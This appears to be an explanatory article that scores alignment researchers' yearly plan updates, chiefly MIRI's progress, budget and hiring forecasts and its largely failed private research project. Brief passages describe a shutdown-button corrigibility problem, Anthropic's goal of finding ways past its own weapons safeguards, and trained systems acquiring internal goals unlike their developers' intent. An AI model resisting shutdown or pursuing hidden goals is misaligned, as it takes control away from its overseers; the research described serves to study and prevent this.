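# Yearly plan updates by alignment researchers, compared with what they had predicted

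## What a yearly plan update is, and how one can be scored

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. A plan update is a post that some alignment researchers publish every year, often around December, to report what they did, set out what they will do next and sometimes estimate how long it will take. The best-documented series come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, and from two researchers, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes. Because the posts stay online, anyone can compare an old forecast with the same author's later account of what happened. Scoring the forecasts fairly takes some care, since few of the authors wrote their plans to be graded.

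### What alignment researchers work on

Definitions of alignment vary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, gives a common one, which is making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists do not really know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so most current research deals with behaviour alone. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the word often disagree about what they are trying to align. On one reading, an aligned system reliably does the task a user gives it. Byrnes is concerned with a more distant danger, a future AI with bad motivations and enough ability to act on them against everyone's wishes.

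AI of that ability is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines AGI as AI that can do "most cognitive work as well as humans". OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Byrnes (2025), in his yearly review, *My AGI safety research*, means something more like "a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself". A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, so a forecast of AGI by some date means little unless one knows which definition the forecaster used.

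Two lines of research recur in the updates. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, reasoning and decisions are for an agent that is part of its world. Textbook theories of rational choice treat the agent as separate from the problem, like a player looking down at a chessboard, but a real AI system runs on hardware that it might alter or copy. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2023) illustrates how hard the concepts are to define with the example of a function that takes a low-level simulation of physics and reports whether anything in it copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy is perfect down to the atom, so most of the difficulty is in stating mathematically what makes one thing a copy of another.

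The other is interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its internal workings. A network is a huge set of unlabeled numbers that training has adjusted. A researcher might look for the neuron, or the pattern across many neurons, that becomes active when a text mentions Paris. Often the same neuron also responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers pick a unit that is easy to measure and assume that the network uses the same unit. Many people assume that polysemanticity is unavoidable.

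Neither line of research has an agreed test of success. A definition of "copy", or an account of what some neuron represents, can look promising for years before anyone finds out that it won't produce anything useful. This is a large part of why the forecasts are hard to make and grade.

### Who writes the updates, and for whom

Most researchers who write yearly updates live on grants or work at small nonprofits. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute have supported Byrnes since August 2022. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, set out the next year's work for a single research programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk, on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off. The updates appear on LessWrong, a public discussion site used by much of the field, on its more selective sister site, the Alignment Forum, or on an organization's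 own blog, as with MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reports less regularly. Shah and Farquhar (2026) published *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* nearly two years after the team's last major update.

Donors read these posts when deciding on the next grant, and possible collaborators read them to learn who is working on what. Some posts also invite criticism. Byrnes ended his plan for 2026 by asking anyone who thought he should spend his time differently to make the case. Researchers also write them for themselves. Byrnes found his 2025 research slow going, and kept a list of things he had learned since 2024 to keep his spirits up. Some people also think a plan is worth publishing whatever its merits. Rob Bensinger, writing on behalf of his MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its approach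 to alignment research, although both men disagreed with the approach.

A series of updates over several years also gives readers a track record, which is a second way to estimate how long the next piece of work will take. A researcher who lists the three steps still missing from a proof and allows a month for each is taking the inside view, which means estimating from the details of her own project. If her last four proofs each took a year, she could instead take the outside view, estimating from how similar projects usually go, and expect this one to take about a year too. MIRI supplied material for both views in 2017. Soares based his forecasts on how many hours researchers would put into each area and how easy progress looked, and MIRI printed his forecasts for the two previous years next to the results.

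### Four kinds of statement

MIRI's 2017 post also contains, within a few pages, all four kinds of statement that a grader has to distinguish. The differences are easier to see in an invented example, a nonprofit with two researchers that posts its plans every January.

It expects to spend between $400,000 and $500,000 this year and to hire one more person. Budget and hiring forecasts like these are the easiest part of an update to check, because a reader can compare them with the accounts and the staff page without understanding the research.

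A group might plan activities, such as publishing four posts explaining its method and running a workshop. Checking such a plan is mostly counting, but the count doesn't show much about whether the research is working, since four empty posts fulfil the plan as well as four good ones. Activities are also largely under the researchers' control, so completing them is evidence of diligence more than of foresight.

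The two researchers write that by December they will have proved that their test for whether two networks share a concept still works on noisy data. This is a forecast of a research result, so scoring it requires someone to read the proof and compare the theorem with what they promised. That comparison may be unclear if, for example, they proved it for one kind of noise and the promise didn't specify any. Forecasts about the size of progress are even harder to score. MIRI rated its expected progress in each area from 1 to 5. To judge whether a year's work in decision theory deserved a 3, a reader needs expertise in the subject and a sense of what MIRI meant by "modest".

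Last, the nonprofit puts the chance of AGI before 2035 at 30%. Scoring a forecast about the field or about AI requires a definition and a long wait, and even then one outcome cannot show that 30% was the right number. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The nonprofit would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if AGI arrives before 2035 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way. The score for a single event is mostly luck, but an average over a hundred different questions starts to measure skill. Repeating the AGI forecast every January does not help much, because all the repetitions depend on the same outcome.

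### Five verdicts and four rules

Five verdicts cover what can become of a prediction. The last column follows the invented nonprofit to the next January.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | What the author predicted happened by the due date | Spending came to $460,000 |
| Partly met | A substantial part happened, or the whole under narrower conditions | The researchers proved the theorem for one kind of noise |
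| Missed | The date passed, the goal still stood, and the predicted thing did not happen | They advertised a job all year and hired nobody |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead | A 30% chance of AGI before 2035 |
| Cannot be judged | The wording is too loose, the evidence is missing, or the author changed the plan | "We will deepen our understanding of concepts" |

The first rule is to quote the plan as it was originally worded, because what people did afterwards affects how they remember their plans. At the end of 2025, Byrnes recalled that his plan for the year had been to apply what he already knew directly to the technical alignment problem, and said he had done so. His actual forecast, in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2024), was a little different. He wrote that he would "most likely" start with bigger-picture thinking about safe AGI and eventually return to reverse-engineering human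 social instincts.

The second rule is to fix the due date before looking at the outcome. A plan for 2026 that gives no other date is due on 31 December 2026. The plan in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), posted on 4 December, is therefore not yet due, and neither is DiGiovanni's.

The main evidence for scoring a forecast is the author's own later report, followed by the public output. Only the author knows what happened in private and what a loose phrase was supposed to mean, and an author's admission that a forecast failed is about as strong as evidence gets here. Papers, posts and accounts are useful for checking an author's favourable assessment, or for scoring the forecast if the author never assessed it.

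The fourth rule is never to count a changed plan as a failed forecast. Wentworth, for example, writes that he is "not really optimizing to make the plan happen". He treats plans as possible routes and works on obstacles that block many routes at once, so his method should lead him to switch routes when he learns something. More generally, if a researcher drops a project in March because a better one turned up, we learn nothing about how good her forecasts are.

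The rule lets someone who abandons a failing project early avoid a "missed" that a more stubborn colleague would receive. Considering the reason for the change reduces this problem. If the author reports that the approach did not work, that is a result, and it can settle a forecast about results. If she reports a new opportunity or a new opinion about AGI, the old forecast counts as one that cannot be judged.

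### Vague wording, self-grading and silence

Byrnes's main goal for 2026 was to "solve (or make progress towards solving)" the technical alignment problem for the kind of AGI he studies, or else to prove, or make progress towards proving, that no solution exists. It is hard to imagine a year of honest work that would not meet this goal, so marking it "met" would be correct but nearly uninformative. It is better to score a plan like this on its more specific items. Byrnes listed some, including pseudocode for reward functions (the part of a learning system that defines what counts as success), and a reader can check whether that pseudocode exists.

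This kind of vagueness isn't necessarily evasive. MIRI warned in 2017 that progress in basic research is difficult to predict, and a precise forecast of a discovery would require already knowing much of the discovery. Precision is easier when there is something to measure against. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserve a goal from 19 February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would at least match the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" and said in advance that a report comparing the two sets of findings would determine whether it had met the goal. In October it declared the goal complete. The goal's wording makes it easy to grade, but Anthropic had an existing group to measure against, which a theorist trying to define "copy" does not have.

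Anthropic also graded its own work, as nearly everyone in this field does. Authors with grants to renew may grade themselves generously, but even careful, candid graders face choices that change the result a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the first year of a detailed scenario of AI progress that they had helped to write. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario. Averaging over categories of prediction gave figures between 0.58 and 0.66, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. They preferred the lower figures and explained why. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve they had intended, but at 0.66 times when measured against the one they had published, which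 contained an error. By July, with more data, they had raised their overall estimate from about 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%.

They also quoted the scenario's prose passage by passage and commented on each passage. The scenario had described coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They saw no especially large amount of that, but people were giving agents more autonomy, so they judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct. Under the verdicts above, that is probably a "partly met". Because they quoted the original words, readers can disagree with that judgment. For the yearly updates, some of this comparison with earlier statements comes from readers' comments. Under Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, one commenter objected that his progress looked small next to his earlier statements about how close he was.

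None of this helps when the author stops posting. Sometimes the gap means little, as when Byrnes published no review at the end of 2023 and said a year later that he guessed he had skipped it. In other cases a project has ended and nobody felt like writing about it. If failure makes people less inclined to post, the series that survive will show a better record than the field as a whole, by an unknown amount. Public output can fill some of the gaps, but a lack of papers does not prove a lack of results, because some research is deliberately kept private. MIRI announced in 2017 that it would not publicize a new, exploratory part of its research until at least late that year, partly to avoid speeding up the arrival of AGI.

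## MIRI's numerical forecasts of its own progress and spending

MIRI, whose mission is to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well for humanity, was small when it began to score its own progress. Its core research team grew from three people to six during 2015, the year Nate Soares took over as MIRI's leader. Soares predicted how much progress the team would make in each of five research areas and later graded the results. In April 2017, MIRI published both sets of numbers for 2015 and 2016, along with his predictions for 2017.

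His scale runs from 1 (limited progress) through 2 (weak-to-modest), 3 (modest) and 4 (modest-to-strong) to 5 (sizable). The grade depends on the year's largest technical result in that area, so ten modest results still earn a 3.

### The five research areas

The areas come from MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It argues that some theory is needed before anyone can build a very capable AI safely, much as chess programming needed the idea of searching a tree of moves.

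Soares graded logical uncertainty and naturalized induction together. Someone has logical uncertainty when they can see every part of a complicated machine but don't know what it will do, because working it out takes too long. Naturalized induction is learning about a world that contains the learner, a case that standard theories of learning don't cover.

Decision theory studies which of an agent's available actions is best. Judging this for a deterministic program requires working out what would happen if the program did something it will not do, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for that. For example, if an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself, it makes no sense to vary the agent's move while holding the copy's move fixed.

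Vingean reflection, named after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot predict everything the successor will do. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also makes it hard for a system that relies on formal proof to verify that a similar system reasons soundly.

Error tolerance covers designs that let people correct their mistakes after switching a system on. One toy problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the press.

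Value specification is the problem of getting a system to learn what its operators want. Examples that label happy people as good might teach it to build simple dolls that mimic happiness.

### The result behind the top grade

The first area got a 5 in both years, the second time for a result called logical induction. The result addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't done a calculation yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows this with the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Under ordinary probability theory, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true mathematical statement follows from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, a reasoner must be as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

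In late 2015 MIRI's researchers had split the problem between two algorithms. One learned logical relations, such as that a program cannot output both 3 and 7, and the other learned statistical regularities, such as that 8s and 3s appear equally often in π. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) counts this as the year's most important research advance, although the two methods seemed incompatible. Scott Garrabrant then found a single algorithm that did both.

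The idea works like a stock market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%. Every day a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems, and the prices change. The traders are computer programs, and the prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time (roughly, reasonably fast) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

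Much follows from this one condition. If the market prices "this program outputs 3" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 4" at 50 cents, a trader can sell one share of each, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, because the two statements can't both be true. If the market kept making this mistake with new programs, her profits would grow forever, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually add up to no more than $1, often long before anyone could run the programs. Similarly, if the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents for digits that are hard to predict, a trader can keep buying while limiting how many unsettled shares she holds at once. She wins $1 about one time in ten and makes an average of 5 cents a share, so the price must eventually settle near 10 cents.

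Logical inductors also come to trust their future probabilities more than their present ones, while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But the algorithm has no direct practical use. It wastes computing resources and does not choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The 5 is therefore a grade for a large advance in theory, which was the agenda's goal.

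### The forecasts and the grades

Each entry below gives Soares's prediction, then the grade it later received. Soares and Garrabrant gave the grades for 2017 in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 4 |
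| Error tolerance | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Value specification | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Five of MIRI's ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016 were exactly right. Two forecasts for 2015 missed by 2 steps each, and three for 2016 missed by 3, 2 and 1 steps. The mean absolute error was 1.0 step. Results beat the forecasts by five steps in total and fell short by five, so the average bias was zero.

An error of one step on a five-point scale is about what someone with no knowledge would get by writing 3 in every box or copying last year's grade.

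| Mean absolute error | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares's forecasts | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Always guessing 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Repeating last year's grades | no earlier grades | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Always guessing 3 would have given an average error of 1.2 over the first two years, or twelve steps in total against Soares's ten. Regrading a single area by two steps could remove that difference. His 2016 predictions compare worse, since copying the 2015 grades would have been at least as close in all five areas. He already had those grades, because he wrote them down early in the same year as his 2016 predictions.

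In 2017 Soares did slightly better than either rule, mainly because he cut the forecast for logical uncertainty from 5 to 2 after the big result. The correct figure was 2, so copying the 5 would have missed by three steps. Some of his accuracy came from control rather than foresight, because he also decided where the researchers spent their hours.

### Where the errors fell

Soares predicted modest progress on error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, and both times later gave the actual progress the lowest grade. After the first miss, MIRI wondered whether corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, was less tractable than it had thought. It stayed optimistic because of advances in logical uncertainty and some promising discussions at a colloquium, and it started a programme on machine learning systems that was meant to take about half of its research effort. MIRI's *2016 in review*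 (2017) attributes the second miss partly to the work being preliminary and partly to lost research time. The team had spent much of the year writing up old results and proposals, which Soares called one of its main errors of 2016. Progress on value specification, the programme's other focus, also fell short of its forecast.

Soares made the opposite error on Vingean reflection, where he predicted too little progress. MIRI had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and planned to give it less attention in 2016, so he predicted a 1. Logical induction then solved several old problems in the area, and the grade was a 4. In August 2016, MIRI had published his view that there might be no more easy gains in Vingean reflection without progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory first. In the same post, he predicted sizable progress in logical uncertainty. The two statements suggest a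 fair chance of something better than a 1, but a single number couldn't show that the forecast depended on progress in another area.

The same forecast is harder to excuse a year later. By March 2017 he knew that the new tools worked on Vingean reflection, but he again predicted a 1, and the area again earned a 4. MIRI (2018) reported significant progress that year on the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can build a successor it trusts, which then builds another, and so on. Outsiders had trouble checking this grade because the ratings counted results that MIRI expected to publish but had not yet written up. A paper by Soares on tiling agents was still forthcoming in May 2019. MIRI (2018) also lists the 2016 forecast for the first area as 3, but MIRI's other posts list it as 5.

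### Which forecasts came before the results

MIRI's 2015 forecasts first appear in its review of that year, published in July 2016, in sentences such as "we expected to make modest progress". Nobody outside MIRI could have seen them in advance, so strictly they cannot be judged.

The 2016 forecasts appeared that August, and Soares said he had made them earlier in the year. In the same post, he said that MIRI would soon announce a sizable new result in logical uncertainty. He may well have predicted the 5 for logical uncertainty honestly in the spring, but he already had the result when he published the forecast, so it is weak evidence of foresight. He published the 1 for Vingean reflection only a few weeks before the logical induction paper came out, which suggests that he didn't adjust his forecasts beforehand.

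He promised to publish his predictions early in the year from 2017 on. He kept the promise that year, recording his predictions on 21 March, and MIRI posted them in April. Garrabrant then took over the forecasting and redrew the categories. He merged most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into "robust delegation", and renamed the first area "embedded world-models". He also added "subsystem alignment", which is about keeping the parts of an AI system from working against each other, and a category for everything else.

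Merging three areas into one category made MIRI's 2016 forecasts look more accurate. The separate forecasts had missed by 3, 2 and 1 steps, partly in opposite directions, while the combined category has a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4. The mean error for 2016 drops from 1.2 to 0.33, although the forecasts themselves did not improve. MIRI pointed this out and also printed the figures under the old headings.

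MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gives Garrabrant's own results:

| Area | Predicted for 2018 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The mean absolute error is 0.8 again, but this time every incorrect prediction was too optimistic. MIRI noted that it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected when he made the predictions, and that it did not intend his grades for the public part to indicate its overall progress. The shortfall therefore reflects both slow research and secrecy, and outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. MIRI registered no predictions for 2019 because its disclosures were so hard to predict, and the series ended.

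MIRI registered the remaining ten forecasts, for 2017 and 2018, before the results were known. Five were met (exactly right), three were partly met (off by one step) and two were missed (off by more). Their mean absolute error is 0.8, compared with 1.2 for always guessing 3. This is the best evidence that the forecasters had some predictive skill, though ten forecasts is a very small sample.

The averages also treat the steps of the scale as equal, which they aren't. Soares warned that three "limited" results do not add up to one "modest" one, so missing a 5 by two steps may be a much bigger error than missing a 3 by two. The counts of exact hits don't depend on the size of the steps.

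The grades depend on the graders, who were also the forecasters and sometimes the researchers. One decision in the 2018 grades shows how much discretion they had. Sam Eisenstat had found a result called the untrollable prior, which used ordinary Bayesian methods to solve a problem that had helped to motivate logical induction. Garrabrant thought it worth a 2, but counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, rather than 2018, when someone wrote it up. Embedded world-models therefore got a 1 for 2018. Counting the result towards 2018 would have halved the forecast's error, so Garrabrant's choice made his own forecast look worse. Still, outside graders might not have given MIRI the same scores, and the reviews of its work that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, published in 2016 were much less favourable.

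### Budgets and hiring

MIRI's spending forecasts are easier to score than its progress forecasts because everyone measures dollars the same way. They still were not especially accurate. The table counts a forecast with a range as met only if the outcome falls inside that range.

| Year | Forecast | When MIRI made it | Spending | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1M–2.5M (point estimate $2.25M) | April 2017 | Just below $2.1M | Missed, narrowly |
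| 2018 | $2.8M | December 2017 | Just over $3.75M | Cannot be judged |
| 2019 | $4.4M–5.5M (point estimate $4.8M) | November 2018 | About $6M | Missed |
| 2020 | $6.4M–7.4M (point estimate $6.8M) | December 2019 | Slightly above $7.4M | Missed, narrowly |
| 2021 | $6M–7.5M | December 2020 | $6.8M | Met |

In 2016, MIRI forecast that it would spend $2 million to $2.2 million in 2017. In December 2017, it lowered the forecast to about $1.9 million, citing higher turnover among researchers (MIRI, 2017). The final figure was about 7% under the point estimate.

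The 2018 figure is about a third over the forecast because MIRI changed its plans after a windfall in 2017, so the gap doesn't show that the original forecast was bad. Donors gave $5.8 million that year, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42% of it in cryptocurrency. MIRI used the extra money for recruitment workshops, better-paid internships and a new office, among other things.

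The 2019 miss is more informative because MIRI (2018) explained how it had made the forecast. It estimated a range for each major category of spending and combined the ranges as if they were independent. Nearly all the uncertainty came from how many people it would hire. MIRI acknowledged that the categories were not always independent, and that it had not allowed for spending more in years when it raised more. Ignoring such correlations usually makes a range too narrow, because costs that rise together don't offset each other. The forecast also left out one-time costs such as moving offices, so comparing it with total spending is a little unfair. But MIRI (2019) made the same comparison and said that spending had fallen outside the range.

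MIRI used a similar model to forecast its 2020 spending. MIRI (2020) expected to end the year slightly above the top of its range, about 9% over the point estimate, mostly because of the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. Its 2021 spending was well within the forecast range, according to Intellispect's summary of MIRI's tax filing.

One of MIRI's four ranges contained the actual outcome, and two of the three misses were very close. MIRI never said how likely it thought outcomes were to fall within its ranges. If it meant them as 80% ranges, and the years were independent, there would be about a 3% chance that one or none of the four would contain the outcome. If it meant them as 50% ranges, the chance would be about 31%, so the result would not be unusual.

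MIRI's hiring forecasts were more accurate. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire around ten research staff in two years. It partly met that goal, with eight more staff two years later and a ninth due to start in February 2020. In its 2018 review, published in May 2019, MIRI correctly predicted that it would most likely add six to eight by the end of the year.

### The four promised write-ups

In April 2017 MIRI also announced write-ups explaining its view of the strategic situation on four topics: practical goals and guidelines for AGI projects, why alignment is hard enough to need years of work, why developers need a deep understanding of how their systems think, and how to limit an AGI to particular tasks. MIRI gave no deadline, but the list was part of its plans for the year, so the due date is 31 December 2017.

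MIRI's fundraising post of 1 December sketches its strategy, working backwards from a good long-run future. To reach that future, humanity would first need a stable period in which to think. That would require ending the immediate danger from AGI, most likely with technology developed by an AGI that performs only a small set of tasks. The project that builds this AGI would need strong security and a comfortable lead, and its developers would have to understand how every part of the AGI solves problems.

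All four topics are covered, but some get only a few sentences. MIRI also published two dialogues that year about the "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system's safety could fail, which cover in more depth why alignment is hard. In the fundraising post, MIRI said it had not yet written up much of its thinking in any detail and promised more write-ups soon. It partly kept that promise. In 2017 Yudkowsky drafted a longer account of what an adequate AGI project would look like, but MIRI's staff never managed a revision they were happy with and released the draft years later, almost unedited.

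## MIRI's 2017 research directions and the 2020 report that they had largely failed

The forecasts that Soares and Garrabrant scored covered only the research MIRI expected to publish. From 2017, MIRI's largest research project was private. MIRI wrote about it every year, with great enthusiasm in 2018 and some disappointment in 2019, and in December 2020 Soares reported that it had "largely failed". These posts give no numerical forecasts for the project, but together they contain about a dozen checkable expectations.

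### An alternative to gradient descent

Gradient descent is the method used to train nearly all modern AI. A neural network starts out as a huge set of arbitrary numbers. The training program measures how wrong the network's output is on some examples, works out which way to nudge each number to make the error slightly smaller, nudges them all and repeats the process with more examples. After enough rounds the network can translate French or play Go, but nobody designed the procedure it uses, and working out that procedure from the numbers is very hard.

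In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) compared training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, yet it produced people who want ice cream and use birth control. Training could likewise produce a system whose internal goals differ from those its developers intended. Soares thought that an AGI built on the same principles as the systems of the time would be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made those systems much more robust. MIRI therefore looked for a replacement for gradient descent.

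The main strand of the work sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", the search for whatever best achieves some goal. The new methods had to be about as widely applicable as gradient descent, but much easier to understand and direct toward a chosen goal. They could be slower and use more computing power. A second strand looked for parts of thinking that people could read directly. Older AI programs made of hand-written logical rules allow this, but Soares did not want to go back to them. The third strand was experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

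MIRI published hardly any technical detail beyond this. Soares gave one example of how the work might help, which was in answering whether anyone can put a reliable upper limit on how much optimization happens inside an optimizer. Such a limit might be useful because a system that searches for good bridge designs could contain a second search process with goals of its own.

MIRI's researchers wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks, before a program runs, that its parts fit together. They also used type theory, the mathematics behind such checks. In a sufficiently expressive system, a type can specify "a list in alphabetical order", and any program that passes the check will return one. Two years earlier, MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) had advertised for someone to implement a strongly typed language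 within that same language, in order to understand systems that prove theorems about other systems like themselves. MIRI did not say whether the private project grew out of this one, but the advertisement gives some idea of what it wanted from type theory.

In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer, with initial funding from the long-time donor Jaan Tallinn. Kmett divided his time between recruiting and his own research on programming languages. A year later Buck Shlegeris, who did both recruitment and technical work at MIRI, invited questions from the public in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his private research there as thinking about various kinds of maths and implementing related things.

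Soares wanted the project to produce what he called deconfusion, the ability to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He did not expect it to produce useful software any time soon. His example of deconfusion was infinity, which confused him when he was ten. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides? Ten years later he had learned the concepts mathematicians had developed for such questions, and was no longer confused. By this standard logical induction was a success even though no engineer used it, because a few years earlier nobody could have written down a theory for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

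Deconfusion is hard to grade, even with full access to the research. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for it was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI's staff had views about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but didn't publish a list that anyone could later compare with the results.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

When MIRI announced the secrecy in April 2017, it planned to reconsider in the autumn whether to make some of the exploratory work public. By November 2018, it kept most of its research private by default and released results only by explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

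Soares used two analogies to explain the main worry, that some of MIRI's insights might help people build powerful AI sooner. Some insights might be like interval arithmetic. An ordinary calculator gives the square root of 2 as about 1.414, while interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. If MIRI's insights were of this kind, it should spread them as widely as possible. The worrying kind would be like probability theory, which cannot recognize a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight was, since the consequences might take five or ten years to appear.

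He noted that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because new theoretical ideas would have little time to influence how anyone builds it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares also thought privacy would speed up the research. He and some other researchers had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet considered. At retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything, they reported thinking more freely. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also takes time, and he doubted outsiders got much from it. He compared MIRI's work at the time to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism that most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

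These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy. A group could let people think freely by keeping its brainstorming private and publishing the results a year later. Only the worry about powerful AI justifies withholding finished results for much longer. That worry is in slight tension with the claim that MIRI's early ideas were of almost no use to anyone else, though Soares could reasonably answer that an idea that is useless now may be dangerous in ten years.

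Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would have more trouble attracting and assessing new researchers, and more trouble raising money, because donors would see less of its work. It would also get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. The totals don't clearly show an effect on fundraising. By the time of its 2020 update, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than in all of 2017, when it had a windfall. It might have raised still more with public results to show.

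The loss of feedback is harder to measure, but a later project suggests that it was real. From September 2022, Soares loosely mentored a small team at MIRI that worked on idealized forms of goal-directed thinking. Thomas Kwa, one of its members, described the experience in the dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Soares would not tell the team most of his detailed ideas, because he considered them too close to insights that would make AI more powerful. The team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share, and they often could not tell which of their own ideas derived from his, so they were reluctant to share anything. When they eventually discussed the work with Shlegeris, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Another member, Jeremy Gillen, found the secrecy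 rules basically reasonable.

### How the yearly reports changed

MIRI set low expectations at the start. In April 2017 it called the new directions "very preliminary and exploratory". That December, MIRI (2017) announced in its fundraising post that it would try out more ideas in software and hire engineers to help. In a footnote, it warned that most things tried in an experiment don't work and that it did not want anyone to expect immediate success.

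MIRI sounded much more optimistic in November 2018. MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the work about three years earlier, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. Soares now wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped that it might eventually lead to ways to attack every basic problem in aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks. He also said that good engineers could now speed up MIRI's research, which previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could do. In its review of 2017, published late that month, MIRI said it was still "very excited" about the new research.

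Neither post contained a sign of trouble in the project itself, but a reader taking the outside view could have found one in the last new programme MIRI had started, its 2016 work on machine learning systems. The researchers on that programme moved on to other projects in 2017, and MIRI reported that the problems had seemed less obviously tractable than the rest of its work. One earlier case is limited evidence, but it shows the same organization starting a new line of research and losing momentum within about a year.

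The first visible sign of trouble with the private project came in December 2019, when MIRI's fundraising post quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than expected (MIRI, 2019). He did have "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues might notice that three apparently different problems all required order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparing things. But he had expected more exciting results by then, and was disappointed by how much time he had instead spent clearing up his own confusions. He still expected such results "reasonably soon".

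The team had roughly doubled over the previous two years. Progress should have been speeding up if it depended on how many good engineers and mathematicians MIRI had. New staff take time to become productive, so this wasn't conclusive, but MIRI did not discuss the discrepancy. It said it remained optimistic about turning more staff hours into faster progress, and it planned to hire about ten more people. Soares's evidence of steady progress was also mainly a feeling of understanding, which can grow for a long time without producing a result.

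His forecast had already slipped once, and he explicitly based the new one on his inside view. He rightly pointed out that in this kind of research years often pass between sizeable results, but this also means that a year without results could be very weak evidence of whether the research was failing. The post was also an appeal for $1 million, and a donor who read it quickly would probably have come away reassured.

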